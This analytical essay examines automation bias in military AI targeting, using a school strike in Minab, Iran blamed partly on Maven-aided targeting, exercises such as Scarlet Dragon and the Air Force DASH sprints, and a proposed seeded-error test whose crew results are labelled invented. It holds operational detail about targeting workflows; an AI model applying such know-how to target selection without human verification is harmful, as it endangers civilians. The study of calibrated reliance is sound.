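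Centcom's staff also had much easier access to evidence that could have corrected the mistake than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did. They had little time in the final days, but signs of a school had been visible in commercial satellite pictures for years. A routine check of the database in 2024 would have taken almost no effort.

### Official findings

The Pentagon has not published its findings, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October 2026 that the full report had been nearly complete for several months. Its sources said advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing and there was nothing to announce. The House and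 Senate versions of the annual defence bill both contain language meant to force the report's release.

The most detailed public finding by an official body therefore comes from the United Nations, not the Pentagon. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's non-binding report said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

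The missiles, the deaths and the school's visible separation from the base are well supported. The claims about Maven's role and the staff's reliance on it come from unnamed officials describing an unpublished report. Their description may be accurate, but people under investigation and their colleagues might prefer an account that puts some of the blame on a computer.

### Signals from the top

In his "AI-first" strategy of January 2026, Hegseth directed the US military to adopt AI much faster. He treated speed as the way to win a long competition, and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using systems that did not yet behave exactly as intended. This was guidance about adopting technology and did not order anyone to approve a target without checking it. But an ambitious officer could infer that acting too slowly would damage his career more than relying on an imperfect system.

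Hegseth also dismantled most of the teams that worked on preventing civilian harm. The Biden administration had built them up after a misidentification led to a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he had cut staff across several teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, and that Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

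Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error. The cuts would have made a full review of the list almost impossible. At 30 minutes per site and 12 hours a day, ten reviewers could cover 1,000 sites in just over four days, while one would need six weeks.

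The cuts are a clearer signal than the strategy because they removed people whose job was to raise objections. They also reduced staffing, which would have affected a sceptical command as well as a trusting one, because an officer who wanted a second opinion on a site had fewer people to ask.

The argument about responsibility has since become partisan. In November, a resolution to impeach Hegseth cited cuts made to the civilian-harm office before the school strike, according to The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026). The House voted 211 to 204 to send the resolution to a committee, which effectively killed it, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. Hegseth called the charges partisan policy disagreements and said the effort would punish "warriors" for lawful operations. The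 vote was about much more than Minab, including whether the war was legal, so it is weak evidence of how Congress judges the use of AI.

### The argument over speed

Commanders have good reasons to want fast targeting. American planners hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a missile launcher that survives the first day of strikes may kill people the next day. Rival states are also developing similar systems. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the Israeli military says that Gospel helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Critics told OPB that the system was unproven, and a fair test would need to compare strikes chosen with and without it.

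These reasons apply more to some targets than others. In the referral model, the harm from delay is large for a launcher that is about to move and small for a building that has stood in the same place for years. An order to hit 1,000 targets in a day requires staff to process the buildings as quickly as the launchers. Planners could justify striking buildings quickly on the grounds that surprise works only once and a headquarters left standing on the first day may be empty on the second, but staff could have verified fixed sites long before the order.

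Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Minab fits this warning because analysts, lawyers and commanders normally take part in the process that the site passed through. Their approval provides little protection when they all rely on the same database entry.

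The article in War on the Rocks accepts much of the case for speed but argues that armed forces cannot keep their existing review process and work at the pace AI allows. It proposes using AI to challenge the recommendations, with one system constantly looking for legal, ethical and strategic reasons not to strike. It concedes that questioning the machine can use up the time the machine saved, and that software may have narrowed the choices before a commander sees them.

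Palantir has since built something like this. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and that it has already caught some anomalies. Centcom's staff had expected Maven to do this before it could. They now have more reason to expect it, but how far they should rely on the check depends on how many bad entries it misses, which Palantir has not published.

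## Exercises, feedback and testing in units

Expectations like those at Centcom may start with a briefing, but soldiers also form them by using a system repeatedly. Somebody acts on a recommendation, and the crew may or may not learn the outcome. Either way, the crew forms a view of how much checking the system needs, and newcomers learn it from them.

In combat, a crew often does not learn the outcome and may count a mistaken strike as a success. Exercises can give much better feedback, because the organisers know which targets are genuine and can tell the crew afterwards.

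### How crews learn to stop checking

Suppose a crew receives 50 recommendations in an exercise, all of them right, and needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 100 minutes and changes no decisions. If the umpire scores only speed, the crew will also lose to one that never checks. The crew could reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time. That is true in the exercise, but acting on it could be disastrous in a war where data links fail. Patriot crews who trained by rote before 2003 probably learned a similar lesson.

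People also take more risks with technology they believe is safe. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, call this behavioural adaptation. They cite drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and followed other cars more closely than drivers without them, but they concede that later research found a less clear link between safety measures and risk-taking than early work had. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems, which could be less capable. A unit that trains with clean data and deploys with patchy data may carry over its trust in the same way.

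One conspicuous failure can have the opposite effect. In a study by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, many of the trainee officers stopped trusting the labels after the first wrong one. A crew's trust then depends heavily on luck. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time and each crew sees 20 recommendations, about 36 per cent of crews will see no mistakes, while 23 per cent will see at least one in the first five. Some crews would decide that the software never fails and others that the same software is useless.

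### Scarlet Dragon

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, developed its version of Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters and now runs three times a year, according to the U.S. Department of War. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how participants practise the whole targeting process, from finding a possible target and checking that it is lawful to assigning a unit to fire. They start with simulations and finish by firing live rounds at practice targets.

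The Navy, Air Force and Space Force have joined the Army in these exercises, and NATO members took part in 2023. At least 21 software companies have worked on the system, and some of Probasco's interviewees put the number as high as 70. The companies worked in 90-day cycles, timed so that each new version was used in a military exercise that would quickly reveal its faults. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them to use the software and noted what frustrated them. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, they told the developers, who improved the algorithm.

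Some soldiers at first doubted that AI would be useful to the artillery. One told the researchers, "This s--- don't work." Experience overcame most of these doubts, but operators later switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. They could see the software's performance change and had someone to report it to. Their behaviour was close to calibrated reliance, because they trusted the software in some conditions and not in others.

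However, Probasco does not report how often operators missed a drop in accuracy or switched off an algorithm that was working well. She relied on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors involved in the project, and on a visit to one event in June 2023. She also chose the case because it was a success, so it cannot show how often close contact between soldiers and engineers produces this habit elsewhere.

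The best-known claim about Scarlet Dragon is that about 20 people using Maven matched the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. This measures how many people a headquarters needs to reach a certain level of efficiency, not how many of the targets were wrong or how many errors the 20 people caught. A hundredfold saving in staff is impressive even if it is only roughly right, but the comparison is between an exercise and a war, and the figure of 20 presumably leaves out the engineers and the people who maintain the target databases. Kahn and colleagues cite the same work for the claim that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but they seem to have mistaken the saving in staff for a saving in time.

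General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when the exercises began, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting instead of by software milestones. This let the developers change course when something did not work and showed everyone what the general valued. C4ISRNET reports that soldiers can now pass a target in under a minute, and that the eventual goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, or 24 seconds each from an analyst, a targeting officer and a commander if all three had to look at it.

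Kurilla later led Centcom, where he introduced elements of Maven. The headquarters that planned the strikes on Iran may have adopted habits from the exercises along with Maven, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Later rounds of Scarlet Dragon have tested other equipment. Hocson (2026), in *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners*, describes soldiers flying small drones in August 2026 to see whether sensors could detect and track them.

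### The Air Force's battle-management experiments

Since 2025, the US Air Force has run a series of short experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies and a military team build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Most of the published figures are the Air Force's own, from Deb Henley, who writes for the public affairs office of a wing involved in the experiments. In Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), a colonel credits the first round's software with faster and better decisions. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* cites a seven-fold increase in speed.

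In the second round, seven teams built software to choose the best available weapon for a target. Developers first watched crews work without it, and the final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the tools. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

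Each problem had 300 solutions. One algorithm's recommendations were valid only 70 per cent of the time, although a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. If 30 per cent of 300 solutions were invalid, a crew would have 90 bad ones to find, and checking all 300 at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes. In practice a crew would probably look only at the top few, so the important question is whether it would notice that the highest-ranked option was bad, which the published results do not cover.

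The third round, in September 2025, asked American, Canadian and British personnel to plan courses of action, such as carrying out an air strike or protecting a drifting warship. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Software was up to 90 per cent faster, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid.

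Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, but the developers of the best tool had reformatted them all for their software. The headline comparison is between the best of several tools and a typical human performance, so the best human crew may have done much better than 48 per cent.

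The comparison also does not show what people did when a machine gave them a bad plan, because it scores plans by people against plans by machines. Henley reports that participants' trust rose as they used the tools. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had started out sceptical, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that were useful to build on, which sounds sensible. Rising trust is only an improvement, however, if it rises more for better tools. The Air Force had a good opportunity to test this, with several tools of different quality in the same room, but its published accounts do not compare operators' trust in each tool with the tool's accuracy.

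In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH. One kind recommended what could be done about a target, another chose the means, and the last built a full plan. Linking tools can multiply errors, because if each of three steps is right 90 per cent of the time and the errors are unrelated, the whole chain is right only 73 per cent of the time. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed up to an hour for one tasking. A week later, with the software's help, the team finished five or six in that time, though the week's practice may account for some of the gain. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that the Air Force was still analysing the data.

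Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes how software in the latest DASH round showed crews and companies how each run had gone, with and without the new tools. Units need this kind of prompt feedback to learn. But the "process execution metrics" mentioned in the account may mostly record speed, and the account gives no figures for errors or for how often operators followed bad advice.

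### Soldiers, drones and robot dogs

US Army researchers have studied trust at six events among dismounted soldiers, who fight on foot. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes work with 114 soldiers, most of them infantry.

| Event | Soldiers | What they worked with |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Imagined armed drones and four-legged robots |
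| Drone demonstration | 10 | Four types of drone |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Simulated armed drone and four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | New systems from several companies, including an armed drone |
| Engineering event | 23 | Four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software |
| Live fire | 24 | Armed drone (18 soldiers) or armed four-legged robot (6) |

At the force-on-force exercises, soldiers answered questions about trust before and after training, and again after missions with a platoon and a company. Researchers spent a month with them, fitted them with body cameras and recorded them as they planned, fought and reviewed their missions. The live-fire event came closest to an experiment on failure, because the researchers assigned soldiers to three groups whose drones had different levels of success. It ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also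 malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers completed a round of practice with it.

These designs could show how trust changes after a success or a breakdown, but Mezzacappa and colleagues had not finished their analysis and report no such result. Their questionnaire asked soldiers to compare AI with a "battle buddy". Factor analysis, which groups questions that people answer in similar ways, produced four groups. One made little sense, and the researchers concluded that the questionnaire might not clearly measure trust. They blame this partly on confusing questions, some of which asked about two things at once.

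The recordings may be more useful than the questionnaire. A soldier who rates their trust in a drone at four out of five but still sends somebody to look around the corner is not relying on it much. Most of the equipment was armed, and soldiers may treat a robot that could shoot them differently from software that ranks targets.

### A unit test with seeded errors

A unit could measure its reliance directly with seeded errors, which are wrong recommendations that organisers insert in training to see whether the crew catches them. Suppose a crew uses its normal software in exercises over several weeks, with no live weapons connected. It receives 600 recommendations, and the organisers make 60 of them wrong. The errors imitate faults the system could have, such as an outdated database entry or an identification that relies on a failed data link.

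Each seeded error has to leave evidence that the crew could find in the time available, because otherwise the result would depend on luck. The errors should also be fairly rare, because a crew that sees as many wrong recommendations as right ones will sensibly ignore them all. Crews should know that organisers sometimes plant errors, but not when. Even an error rate of one in ten may be higher than crews would meet in war, so they may be more alert in the test than on a quiet night at sea. The organisers should also suppress a few genuine alerts and count separately how often the crew misses the threat.

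Here are invented results for three crews that each received the same 600 recommendations.

| | Crew A | Crew B | Crew C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (of 60) | 3 | 24 | 1 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 39 | 30 | 55 |
| Wrong advice referred upward | 18 | 6 | 4 |
| Right advice rejected (of 540) | 10 | 4 | 280 |
| Right advice referred upward | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| Typical time per decision | 70 seconds | 25 seconds | 30 seconds |

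A commander who scored only speed would rate Crew B highest, even though it accepted 40 per cent of the wrong advice. Counting only accepted errors would favour Crew C, which discarded more than half of the good advice. Crew A looks best, but someone has to track what happens to the 18 errors it referred to its superior. If the superior catches only 20 per cent of them, about 14 get through, and Crew A's total of accepted errors rises from 3 to 17.

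A perfect score can also mislead. If a crew's true rate of accepting wrong advice is p, its chance of accepting none in n trials with wrong advice is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate consistent with a perfect score at 95 per cent confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That rate is about 14 per cent for 20 trials and about 5 per cent for 60. A crew would need a perfect score in about 300 trials to bring it down to 1 per cent. If 100 targets on a list were wrong, a crew would accept 14 of them at a rate of 14 per cent and five at a rate of 5 per cent.

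The formula assumes that the trials are independent. They would not be independent if one crew faced all 60 errors in an afternoon, because catching one error would make the crew more alert to the next. If the errors were divided among ten crews, each would see only six, and a crew that caught all six could still have a true miss rate of 39 per cent.

The same test could show how much a unit's rewards affect its crews' decisions. The organisers could tell a randomly chosen half of the crews that the fastest will win, and tell the other half that they will lose points for every wrong recommendation they accept and every good one they reject. If the second half accepted far fewer wrong recommendations with the same software and training, the unit could improve its results by changing what its commander praises.

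### What might help, and how good the evidence is

Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for people who use automated systems. Their evidence comes largely from Tesla drivers, who can learn about a car's automation by trial and error. US regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. The crashes show that drivers learn poorly from experience alone, but not that a qualification would have prevented them. Patriot crews were already qualified in 2003, so a standard has to include catching the system's mistakes. Qualifications also have to expire, because the software changes. Maven's developers worked in 90-day cycles, so an operator who qualified in January could be using quite different software by the summer.

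Christianson and colleagues, two of whom were serving aviators, propose evaluating AI operators continuously, as air forces do with aircrew, and introducing each system in training before fully certifying it. They base their argument on aviation's safety record and do not compare units that adopted these practices with units that did not.

Manual practice means regularly doing the job without the software. The argument for it is that people can hardly check work they cannot do themselves, but the aircraft-identification experiments gave mixed evidence on whether skill protects against bad advice. In the third DASH round, officers' own plans were valid only half the time, so without more practice they might struggle to spot a bad plan from a machine, though judging a plan may be easier than making one. The Air Force already runs its crews without software for comparison, and a unit could use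 such runs as practice with few extra resources.

The best evidence for protected dissent is still the 1980s study of American aircraft carriers, which had no comparison group. At MASH, finding fault was part of the participants' job, and developers sat behind them to hear it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's lead for the experiment reported a remarkable increase in the volume and quality of plans in the second week, but by then the crews had more practice and the software had changed. Criticising software to an engineer who has asked for comments is also much easier than questioning a general's target list.

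After-action review, in which a unit goes over what happened and why, could provide the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought good intuition requires. The evidence for using it with algorithmic advice is indirect. A unit that reviews only its failures will not notice that it accepted 50 correct recommendations without checking any of them. Reviewing successes as well would also help the unit avoid giving too much weight to one embarrassing failure. Deliberately including wrong recommendations in an exercise would help, because everyone at the review could find out which ones had been wrong.

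### What states have promised

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* by October 2024. In the passage that Kahn and colleagues quote, the declaration urges states to train people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its capabilities and limits, can make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and are less prone to automation bias. In May 2025, a United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons produced a provisional text that calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

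These passages do not specify how much training is enough, how states should measure the bias, what rate of accepted errors is tolerable or who would check. A one-hour lecture and a year of exercises with seeded errors could both count as compliance. The passages also do not mention algorithm aversion, so a state could satisfy them with crews like Crew C, who reject most of what the software recommends. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI, as quoted by Mezzacappa and colleagues, aims to "ensure warfighter trust", but trust is desirable only when the system is trustworthy.

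The quoted commitments also cover people's knowledge and judgement but omit the time and staff they need to use that knowledge.
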